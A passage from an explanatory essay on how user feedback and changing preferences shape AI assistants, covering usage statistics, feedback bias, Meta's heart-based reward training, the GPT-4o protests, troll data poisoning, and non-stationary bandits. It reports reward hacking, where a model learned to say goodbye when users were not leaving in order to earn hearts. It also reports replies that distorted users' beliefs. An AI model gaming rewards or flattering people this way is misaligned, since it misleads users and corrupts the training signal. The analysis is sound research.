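The fall in coding help is harder to interpret because Signals omits business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A programmer who switched to Codex would appear to have stopped coding. There is evidence of such a move among Claude's users. Anthropic (2026) reports in its March 2026 Economic Index that computing and mathematical tasks had lost 18% of their share of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat product, since August 2025. Their share rose by 14% in traffic through Anthropic's developer interface, which includes the coding agent Claude Code. If one model serves both the chat app and the coding agent, its users as a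 whole have changed less than the chat figures suggest. But if the company trains mainly on reactions in the chat app, programmers have lost influence even though they still use the model.

### New people or new habits?

The non-work share can rise because the people who already sent more non-work messages now make up more of the traffic, or because people's habits change. A standard calculation separates the two. Let s be the fraction of all messages that a group sends, and m the fraction of that group's messages that are unrelated to work. The overall non-work share is the sum of s × m over all groups, and its change between two dates is

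change in overall share = Σ (Δs × average m) + Σ (average s × Δm)

Here Δ is the later value minus the earlier one, and each average is over the two dates. The sum containing Δs is the composition part, the change due to the groups' sizes with their habits held fixed. The sum containing Δm is the within-group part, the change due to habits with sizes held fixed.

Suppose that an assistant has two groups of users:

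| Group | Share of messages, before and after | Non-work share, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Early sign-ups | 70%, then 40% | 50%, then 62% |
| Later sign-ups | 30%, then 60% | 70%, then 82% |

The overall non-work share rises by 18 points, from 56% to 74%. The change in the mix of users accounts for 6 of those points, because 30% of users shift from a group with a 56% non-work share to one with a 76% share (0.3 × (76 − 56) = 6). The other 12 points come from changes within the groups, since the non-work share rose by 12 points in each.

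The same calculation works for feedback if s is a group's effective weight and m is the share of its verdicts that favour warm replies. Population shift and reporting shift then appear in the composition part, and preference change appears in the within-group part. Induced change can appear in either.

Non-work use of ChatGPT grew more because existing users changed their habits than because new users joined. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they signed up and found that more than two thirds of the growth took place within these cohorts, including among people who had joined early.

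The Signals figures support this, at least for gender. With only two groups, the composition part equals the change in one group's share multiplied by the difference between the groups' habits. Feminine names gained 9.6 points of message share between July 2024 and September 2026, while work fell by 19.4 points. Even if men had used ChatGPT only for work and women had never done so, the change in the mix of names would explain just 9.6 points, about half of the fall. With a more plausible gap of 20 points between men and women, it would explain about two. (This assumes that people whose names OpenAI can't classify followed the same pattern as everyone else.)

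Growth within a cohort still doesn't prove that any individual changed. Suppose a cohort has two people, a programmer who sends 90 messages a month about code and a cook who sends 10 about dinner. If the programmer takes her questions to Codex instead, the cohort's non-work share rises from 10% to 100%, although neither person's interests have changed. Dividing users more finely reduces this problem, and following the same accounts over time comes closest to removing it.

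OpenAI followed accounts in a 0.1% sample of those opened between October 2025 and May 2026. After six months, users were sending 50% more messages a day than when they signed up, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of kinds of task is cumulative, so it couldn't fall. OpenAI doesn't say how it treated people who stopped using ChatGPT. If they dropped out of the average, part of the increase in messages comes from losing the least interested users. Still, people probably find more uses for an assistant as they get used to it.

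Changes in the product may also lead to new uses. OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, and by August images and other media had reached 7.8% of messages. Some users may have already wanted images before the release.

### Newcomers and long-standing users of Claude

The data for Claude cover a shorter period. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026, across Claude.ai and the developer interface, and compared them with a sample from November 2025. On Claude.ai, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between the two samples, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to students' winter holidays, and says that a rise in sign-ups around February brought in more casual users.

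Anthropic puts every conversation into one of the three categories, so these figures leave work at 46% in both samples. If coursework had fallen and the ratio of personal to work use had stayed the same, personal use would have risen to 35/81 × 88, or about 38%. Fewer coursework conversations can therefore account for about three of the seven points. The casual newcomers are an obvious possible explanation for the other four. But with two samples three months apart, it is difficult to tell a lasting trend from a seasonal change.

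People who had just signed up also devoted more of their conversations to personal matters than people who had joined a year earlier (44% against 38%). Requests for help with AI research and revising manuscripts tended to come from the longest-standing users, while requests for haikus, sports scores and party food ideas tended to come from newer ones. Conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed if the user had joined at least six months before, although Claude itself judged whether they succeeded.

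Anthropic considers three explanations for these differences. Early adopters may have been unusual from the start, for example because many were programmers. People may learn to use Claude better with practice. Or dissatisfied people may have left, leaving the ones Claude suited. Anthropic can't observe people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude.

Anthropic compared people making very similar requests to test whether long-time users succeeded more often because they brought easier tasks. The gap in success narrowed to about 3 points, and it was about 4 after further adjustments for the model, the type of use and the country. Practice is therefore a reasonable explanation for the remaining gap, but these adjustments can't account for people who stopped using the assistant, who are also missing from new training data.

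The Claude data is compatible with the finding that ChatGPT's existing users moved towards non-work use. Chatterji and colleagues followed cohorts over time, while Anthropic compared different people in the same week. Claude's longer-standing users could also be moving towards personal use and still do less of it than the newcomers.

The two assistants may also have different groups of users. In a later edition of the Index, from June 2026, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 survey respondents to their use of Claude, and only 12% of the respondents were women. This isn't a good estimate of women's share of Claude's users, because people chose whether to respond and Anthropic dropped those with fewer than five sessions. But it is so far from the even balance of men's and women's names on ChatGPT that a real difference seems likely.

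### Weekdays and weekends

Some changes reverse within days. For the June edition, Anthropic sampled conversations continuously instead of for a single week. Personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. This difference of nearly 15 points is about twice the change between November and February. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and people sought advice about sleep most often at around 5 a.m. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, but had dropped sharply by 16 April.

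Much of this cycle probably comes from the same people asking for different things, but the mix of people may change too. The work people bring to Claude on nights and weekends leans towards higher-paid occupations, perhaps because programmers and marketing managers are more likely than clerical staff to work outside office hours.

If a company retrains its assistant every few months, its data will contain many weekends and the weekly cycle will mostly average out. A company that retrains as often as Cursor could train on Saturday's users and then on Monday's. Specialised tools also have a weekly cycle. At weekends, people use Claude Code less for backend systems and debugging, and more for AI agents, trading and games.

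### What people ask for and what they reward

All these figures describe what people ask for, which is only indirect evidence of what they reward. Someone who used to ask about spreadsheets and now asks about recipes may have wanted short answers all along. Another user might ask the same sort of coding question for two years and gradually come to want more explanation, and that change in preference would not appear in any of the usage statistics.

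The categories are also coarse. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared a nationally representative survey of workers with other researchers' measures built from chat logs, and found that those measures tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that span many occupations. A label such as "making decisions" could cover a nurse and a stockbroker who want very different things from a reply.

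Chatterji and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring approval by using a model to estimate user satisfaction. OpenAI describes requests for information or advice, which made up 49% of messages, as "highly rated". But a model's estimate is not the same as a thumbs-up or a kept edit, and a general rating doesn't show which of two replies a group would have preferred.

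## Whose reactions reach the training data?

Usage statistics describe everyone who talks to an assistant, but feedback comes only from the people who react to it. The effective weight of group g, its share of the training signal, is

w_g = (n_g × m_g × f_g) / Σ (n_h × m_h × f_h)

Here n is a group's share of users, m is the number of messages each user in the group sends, and f is the feedback rate, the fraction of those messages whose replies get a reaction. The sum runs over all groups h.

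Suppose that 10% of users send five times as many messages as the others and are four times as likely to react to each reply. Each of them then gives 20 times as much feedback as each of the others, so together they supply 2.0/(2.0 + 0.9), or 69%, of the training signal.

Suppose that 80% of the active users like a warmer style, and 30% of the others do. The share of feedback that favours warmth is then 0.69 × 80% + 0.31 × 30%, or about 64%. The share of users who favour it is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%. A company that read its feedback as a poll would conclude that nearly two thirds of its users want warmth, when only about a third do.

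Training can widen the gap, as it did with the panicking presenter. If the model starts with an even split between warm and blunt replies and β = 0.1, the best policy gives warm replies more than 99% of the time with the 64% signal, but less than 1% of the time with a 35% signal.

Heavy users arguably deserve some extra weight, since somebody who uses an assistant five times as much has more at stake in how it behaves. Counting every message equally would give them that weight. The active group would then supply 36% of the signal, and 48% of the signal would favour warmth, just short of a majority. Any weight beyond that comes from the group's higher feedback rate, and pressing a button more often is a much weaker claim to influence than using the product more.

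### Who leaves feedback

Companies publish very little about whose reactions reach the training data. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, noted that there was no public information on how many people left feedback on ChatGPT or what their characteristics were. They surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, recruiting them through social media, developer forums and a paid research panel. Daily users were more likely than others to have left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments.

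Both associations were weak, and the sample wasn't representative. Daily users also have more chances to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at least once, so the survey doesn't establish that heavy users react to a larger fraction of replies. It supports the m in the formula better than the f. Of the 78 respondents who had left no feedback, about a third said they didn't know they could, which was the most common reason.

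Logs from a chat tool for programmers give firmer evidence that few people use the rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat for nine weeks. In about 6,300 conversations, they rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The ratings came from roughly 120 conversations, so even if each involved a different user, two thirds of the users never rated anything.

People give feedback in words much more often. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) searched the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in each of two public collections and found feedback in 454 from one and 485 from the other. But in one collection, conversations with feedback averaged 5.5 turns, versus 2 for the whole collection. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because nobody can comment on an answer before getting one. Still, learning from typed feedback gives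 more influence to people who have longer conversations.

Whether someone reacts also depends on how the conversation went. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) argues that people respond when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. It cites a deployed system whose feedback suggested that 34% of interactions were good, while the corrected estimate was 83%. If both figures are right, users were about nine times as likely to give feedback on a bad interaction as on a good one. Feedback rates in the same system also differed by a factor of more than 28 between types of interaction.

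The signal a company chooses affects whose approval it can see. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) considers copying as a sign of satisfaction. People who ask factual questions often copy a good answer into a document, while people having an open-ended conversation rarely copy anything, however much they enjoy it. An assistant trained on copying would learn mostly from factual questions. Training on heart reactions would probably have the opposite bias.

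The mix of people who react can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It looked for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. Conversations with such replies became more common, increasing sharply around June 2025. Signs that users were in distress also became more common.

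A shift towards personal topics explains only part of this, because the rates also rose within topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. The study also suggests a possible reporting shift, in which emotional conversations made up more of the feedback because improved models gave people fewer simple failures to report. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

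### What Meta's assistant learned from hearts

The most detailed public account of training on a feedback button comes from Meta. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, RLUF, that uses these hearts as a reward. The researchers wanted an alternative to expert raters, who follow a company's guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities.

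Hearts don't represent ordinary users especially well either. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. These clustered in recommendations, personal writing and what Han and colleagues call "AI bonding". People often used hearts to end a conversation warmly.

The team chose hearts partly because they predicted retention. When a new user's rate of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot that first day, but people who like a chatbot immediately may both give more hearts and come back, even if the replies they gave hearts to aren't why they return.

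Next, Han and colleagues trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. They used a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, and raised the share of hearted replies from 0.1% to 10% so that the model would have enough of them to learn from. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, so a programmer who is happy with every answer but never uses hearts contributes only negative examples.

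Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, P[Love] scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals, because people rarely reward an assistant for saying no. But it predicted hearts very well in aggregate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score for replies to 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often live users gave hearts.

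The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both learned from expert raters. Only the weight on P[Love] differed. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
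| Live heart rate, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% with the moderate version and 16% with the aggressive one. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

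The goodbyes were reward hacking. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people had been using hearts to sign off. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving. In one conversation, it kept telling the user to take care while the user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

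Among the ten most common uses, hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. These closely match the kinds of conversation that had supplied the hearts used in training. The model had learned what people who give hearts like when they are in the mood to give them.

It is less clear how far that taste spread to other people's replies. P[Love] takes the prompt as input, so it could learn that someone debugging code doesn't want exclamation marks. But if programmers rarely use hearts, it has few examples of what they like and may apply what it learned from companionship conversations instead. The helpfulness reward would partly counteract this. Han and colleagues don't report whether people who never leave hearts found the new versions better or worse.

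The live test couldn't settle that question because it also counted hearts. The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts, up from 1,000. Nobody knows what users thought of the remaining replies. The extra hearts might have come from new people or from the same people pressing more often, and the paper doesn't separate the two. It also reports no repeated rounds of training on the new versions' hearts, so it can't show whether the tilt would grow.

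Han and colleagues calculated significance as though every prompt were independent, but one enthusiastic user may account for many hearts, and such clustering makes the true uncertainty larger. The moderate version's result was only just significant (p = 0.034) and would lose significance if the variance were about a fifth larger. The aggressive version's result would stay significant unless the variance were almost nine times as large.

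### How one reward model combines groups it can't see

Even if a company counted everyone fairly, it would still have to turn many people's verdicts into one reward, and the standard method has a bias of its own. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines the effect of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's verdicts but is missing from the data, such as a person's income, the purpose of their question, or who they are.

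They proved that a reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by their Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. The Borda count of a reply a is the average probability that it wins a comparison:

BC(a) = average over all replies b of P(a preferred to b)

The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward that can take any value for each reply, and comparisons that cover all pairs equally often. When people from several groups supply the verdicts, each P is an average of the groups' own probabilities, weighted by effective weight. The same is therefore true of the Borda count:

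BC(a) = Σ w_g × BC_g(a)

where BC_g is the count using only group g's verdicts. This makes precise the sense in which active users have more votes.

The result can differ from a majority vote. Take three replies to the nervous presenter: a blunt one, a warm one and a gushing one. Suppose programmers supply 60% of the verdicts and prefer blunt to warm and warm to gushing. Companionship users supply 40% and prefer warm to gushing and gushing to blunt. The replies then win the following shares of comparisons:

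| Reply | Against blunt | Against warm | Against gushing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Warm | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Gushing | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The warm reply gets the highest reward, although people chose the blunt one over it in 60% of their comparisons of the two. (Leaving out each reply's comparison with itself doesn't change the ranking.) The blunt reply would come first if the gushing one weren't in the dataset. So the winner depends both on what people think of the top two replies and on which other replies they happened to compare.

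In this case the compromise seems reasonable, since nobody gets their last choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more troubling example. A chatbot advises school students, mostly from wealthier families, on applying to college. It asks them whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Most say no, so training removes the information. The majority gets slightly tidier answers, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

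Comparisons record which reply a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. If 80% of students lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10, the average gain is 1.2 points, but the comparisons still go 80–20 against mentioning it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone when there is hidden context. Reweighting the groups to match their shares of users wouldn't solve this, because the low-income students would still be outvoted 80 to 20.

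If the hidden differences act like random noise that affects every reply in the same way, the learned reward still ranks replies by their average benefit. It is also not obvious that strong feelings should always count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the programmers in the example with three replies pretended to like the warm reply least, it would win 40% of its comparisons, the gushing reply 50% and the blunt one 60%, so the programmers would get their first choice. An ordinary user has little reason to do this, because one person's verdict among millions changes nothing, but a large, organised group might.

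Hidden disagreement can still be detected. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each reply instead of one number. They tested these on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. A company could use a drop like that as a warning that it is averaging over people who want different things, though it couldn't tell from the drop who those people are or how many there are.

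### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

A small group can influence an assistant through public protest as well as through feedback buttons. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, the model that had become so flattering after its April update. OpenAI provided no transition period (Willison, 2025). Users began protesting within hours, many of them on X under the hashtag #keep4o.

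OpenAI gave way almost immediately. On 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to watch how much they used it. By 12 August the model was available to all paying users. OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had acted on clear feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" who wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

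The visible protest came from few people. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected the 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. They came from 381 accounts. The ten most active accounts, fewer than 3% of the total, wrote 28% of the posts, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. A count of posts would therefore have mostly reflected the views of a few dozen people.

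A larger collection, from *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), shows similar persistence. Its 61,846 original posts, written in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts each. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so the accounts amounted to less than one user in 100,000. Many people who missed GPT-4o will have complained elsewhere or not at all, and we can't tell from these figures how many.

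Their reasons were more varied than the popular picture of people mourning a chatbot suggests. About 27% of the posts in Lai's collection expressed an emotional bond with GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and some did both. Wu used a language model to classify the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o. Of the posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust and an ongoing relationship, 31% mentioned GPT-4o's style and the quality of its replies, 29% mentioned users' rights, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement.

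On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. People protested again, partly because they found GPT-4o's successor cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead and removed the model on 13 February.

The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. GPT-4o had returned only for paying users, who had to select it themselves, so most of the people in the denominator had no access to it. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model regardless of the user's choice, which interfered with the conversations many GPT-4o enthusiasts cared about. Even 0.1% of a user base that large could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

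Restoring GPT-4o as an option didn't directly harm other users. The protest's effect on later models is more relevant to preference drift. OpenAI wrote that the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, through changes to their personality, better support for creative work and more settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Unlike an optional setting, a change to the default personality affects everyone, including people who were happy with GPT-5 and so had no reason to post about it. OpenAI didn't say how much of the change was to the default personality, or whether it had trained on users' reactions to produce it.

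### When a small group is right

Feedback from a few people can be worth following when they are the only ones a problem affects. Suppose an update breaks the formatting that screen readers rely on. Perhaps one user in 500 will notice, and all the complaints will come from that group, so its effective weight on the subject is 100%. A company that scaled the complaints down to match the group's share of users would leave the fault in place.

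Users can also notice problems that automated checks miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise their answers with and without seeing the user's objection. Some tasks were artificial, so that the researchers knew the right correction. Revisions that used the feedback fixed the problem significantly more often. But when the fix was possible only with the feedback, language models acting as judges frequently preferred the revision that hadn't fixed the problem. A company that used such a judge to screen out unreliable complaints could discard correct ones.

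The GPT-4o protests can be read in two ways. Wu argues that users' experience can reveal effects of a model change that a company would otherwise overlook, and that it should count in decisions about retiring models. Someone who had built a working routine around GPT-4o lost something real that a casual user wouldn't have noticed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) presents the opposing view, that the protest was grief over a lost attachment rather than a reasoned judgement that the new model was less capable. It cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make the strength of the protest a reason for concern.

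Users can only report the harms they recognise. In the Claude ratings, users gave a higher proportion of thumbs-up than average to conversations that had the potential to distort their beliefs or take over their decisions, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgements against their own values, since users often expressed regret in those conversations. An active minority may therefore be the first to notice a harm, or may favour responses that cause one.

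It helps to separate faults from tastes. One good report is enough for an engineer to check whether an update has broken screen readers. But how warm a default personality should be depends on how many people want warmth, and the volume of complaints is a poor guide to that.

### Hostile feedback

Some people give feedback in order to make an assistant worse. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from conversation, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist and other offensive messages. Some of these messages repeated users' words on command, so learning didn't cause all of the damage. A small number of hostile users can supply much of the feedback. If 1% of users each leave a hundred times as much feedback as each of the others, they supply about half of the total.

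Meta ran into this problem with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to the public in 2022. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* that paid raters judged 31% of users' messages to be poor quality, for instance because they were off topic or nonsensical. Of these poor-quality messages, 42% were rude or inappropriate.

To test defences, Ju and colleagues simulated a mix of helpers and trolls. Each user labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learned from the labels. Helpers always gave the right label, while the standard trolls gave the wrong one 80% of the time. The classifier's error rate was 4% with helpers alone and 31% when half of the users were trolls.

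The defences relied on cross-checking. The researchers split the data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one part, and treated a user's label in the remaining part as suspicious if it disagreed with the classifier's prediction. Removing suspicious labels individually reduced the error rate to 19%. Removing every label from users with too many suspicious ones reduced it only to 23%, because even trolls had supplied some good labels. The best method dropped the worst users entirely, then removed suspicious labels from the rest, and reached 12%. Perfect knowledge of which labels were bad would have given 8%.

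The method failed against trolls who supplied only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all as safe. Ordinary training had an error rate of 21% in that case, and the combined filter raised it to 28%.

Using the same approach for preferences would cause a bigger problem. Whether a message is unsafe usually has a right answer, so a user who keeps disagreeing with the classifier is probably careless or malicious. On matters of taste, the filter would only measure disagreement with whoever supplied most of the data. In the example where a tenth of users provide 69% of the signal, a model trained on the pooled verdicts would predict that people prefer warm replies. The filter would then remove users who consistently chose blunt replies as trolls, although they make up 65% of the assistant's users.

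## Can a learner follow changing preferences without chasing noise?

An assistant that gives old feedback too much weight keeps following preferences users no longer have, but if it gives that feedback too little weight, it changes its behavior after every unusual week. Researchers usually study this trade-off using a mathematical problem called the multi-armed bandit.

### When the best choice changes

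A gambler faces K slot machines, called arms, and pulls one in each of T rounds. Each arm pays out at its own unknown average rate, and the gambler learns about an arm only by pulling it, so he must divide his pulls between exploiting the arm that has paid best so far and exploring the others. For an assistant, the arms might be styles of reply and the payout a thumbs-up.

Regret is the reward the gambler loses by not always pulling the best arm. A standard method, UCB-1 ("upper confidence bound"), scores each arm by its average payout so far plus a bonus that is larger for arms with fewer pulls, then pulls the arm with the highest score. If the payout rates never change, its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

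If the rates do change, comparing the gambler with the best single arm stops being informative. *ANACONDA* (2022) considers a game in which arm 1 is best for the first half and arm 2 for the second. A gambler who pulls arm 1 throughout does about as well as any fixed choice could, yet he pulls the wrong arm half the time. Researchers therefore use dynamic regret:

dynamic regret = Σ (μ*_t − μ_t(a_t))

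Here μ_t(a_t) is the expected payout of the arm he pulls in round t, and μ*_t is the expected payout of the best arm in that round.

By this stricter measure, UCB-1 can do badly. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, simulated 10,000 rounds with three arms. The chance of a reward was 50% for arm 1 and 30% for arm 2 throughout. For arm 3 it was 40%, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it was 90%. UCB-1 switched to arm 3 very soon after it improved, because it had few results from that arm and so still gave it a large bonus for uncertainty. But when arm 3 got worse again, UCB-1 took a very long time to go back to arm 1, because by then it had a long record of rewards from arm 3. Ignoring the bonuses, an arm with 2,000 pulls at 90% needs another 8,000 at 40% before its average falls to 50%.

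Garivier and Moulines studied two remedies. Sliding-window UCB uses only the latest τ rounds. Discounted UCB uses every round but replaces the plain average with one that weights a payout from round s by γ^(t−s) in round t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 (0.9975 in this simulation). Both methods returned to the best arm much sooner than UCB-1. If the gambler knows roughly how many abrupt changes to expect, he can tune either method so that its regret grows only slightly faster than the square root of T. No method can guarantee slower growth than the square root of T.

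A learner that forgets old feedback also needs to keep trying alternatives. Garivier and Moulines proved that a method that rarely tries the other options will, in some problems, miss a change for a long time. This applies to an assistant whose training has made one style dominant. If it gives warm replies 98% of the time, the company can soon learn that users have tired of warmth, but users get few chances to show that they would now prefer a blunt reply.

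Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, saw something similar in a system that selects product reviews to match a shopper's interests. When they moved a simulated shopper's main interest from one kind of product feature to another, the system followed with a lag. It recovered better when it chose reviews with some randomness than when it always chose the highest-scoring ones.

### How much to remember

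Preferences may also change gradually, so counting abrupt changes can be the wrong way to measure drift. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, instead limited the total amount of movement. Between one round and the next, they took the largest change in any arm's expected payout, and they required these changes to add up to no more than a variation budget V_T:

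Σ max over arms k of |μ_(t+1)(k) − μ_t(k)| ≤ V_T

The payouts may spend this budget steadily, in sudden jumps, or all at the beginning. Besbes and colleagues showed that the best regret any method can guarantee against all such patterns is of the order of

(K × V_T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

A rough calculation that ignores the number of arms explains the exponents. If the learner averages over the last W rounds, random variation causes an error of about 1/√W, which shrinks as W grows. Older observations are also out of date, which causes an error of about W × V_T / T, the average drift over W rounds. This error increases with W. The two errors are equal when W = (T/V_T)^(2/3), and each is then (V_T/T)^(1/3). Adding up that error over T rounds gives V_T^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

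With a million rounds and a budget of 1, for example, the best window is about 10,000 rounds and the error is about 0.01 per round. With a budget of 8, the learner has to rely on less data to keep up with the drift, so the best window shrinks to about 2,500 rounds and the error doubles.

Besbes and colleagues reached this rate, apart from a small factor, with a method that discards everything it has learned and starts again at regular intervals. Discounting leads to the same trade-off. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) sets 1 − γ to K^(−1/3) × (T/V_T)^(−2/3), so the learner's memory, roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds, grows at the same rate as the best window. But if drift continues without slowing for the whole game, the budget grows in proportion to T, and no setting can keep the regret from doing the same.

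These settings depend on how much preferences will drift, which a company won't know. Some newer algorithms adapt without that information, but they can perform worse as a result. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, studied a case with no random noise, where the only difficulty is that an arm may improve while nobody is pulling it. In that case, a single method that must handle every amount of drift does worse than methods tuned to the right amount, and its disadvantage grows at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of rounds per arm.

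Assistants often learn from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. In a "dueling bandit", the learner picks two arms each round and finds out only which one won. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) obtained the same V_T^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) rate for this setting, apart from logarithmic factors. So in theory, learning only which of two replies people prefer doesn't make drift harder to follow.

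### Discounting old feedback when training a language model

Son and colleagues, whose warning about mistaking drift for noise came up earlier, applied discounting to direct preference optimization (DPO). Their method, non-stationary DPO or NS-DPO, starts by adding a date to the reward in the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t))

The company wants the reward at the present time T, but all its comparisons are from earlier times. NS-DPO fits the present reward to all of them and gives older ones less weight:

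loss = −Σ γ^(T−t−1) × log σ(r(x, chosen, T) − r(x, rejected, T))

A comparison from the latest period, T − 1, has a weight of 1, one from the period before has a weight of γ, and so on. DPO replaces the reward with β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that cancels. Making the same substitution here gives

loss = −Σ γ^(T−t−1) × log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

This is the ordinary DPO loss with one extra factor, and setting γ to 1 gives DPO. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies a related idea within a single long conversation, where the user's preferences may change from one turn to the next. It also uses dynamic regret to choose how fast earlier turns should lose weight.

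Son and colleagues proved a limit on NS-DPO's error for a simplified kind of policy with d adjustable parameters. They split the error into a learning error, which comes from having a finite number of noisy verdicts, and a tracking error, which comes from verdicts that reflect older preferences. Let M = 1/(1 − γ) be the length of the memory and B_T the total drift in the ideal parameters. With a steady supply of comparisons, and leaving out constants, the limit on the lost reward is

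1/√M + M × B_T / T

This is the same trade-off as in the bandit calculation. Son and colleagues set M to √(dT/B_T), a fairly short memory that makes the noise term the larger of the two. The limit on lost reward then falls in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, whereas standard methods achieve n^(−1/2) when preferences don't change. Halving the limit therefore takes sixteen times as much data under drift and four times as much without it. The proof assumes that the company knows B_T, has comparisons from every period, and has tried a wide enough range of replies.

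Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on the language model Llama-2-7B, using data in which they controlled the drift. One test used survey questions about global issues and the answers favoured in different countries. The preferred answers followed American opinion for the first 33 of 100 time steps, moved gradually to the opinions of Germany, Japan or Brazil over the next third, and then stayed there. The researchers kept only answers on which the two countries clearly differed. They then tested whether the model ranked pairs of answers to new questions as people in the second country would. NS-DPO was right more than 60% of the time and ordinary DPO about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the date to each prompt didn't help DPO much.

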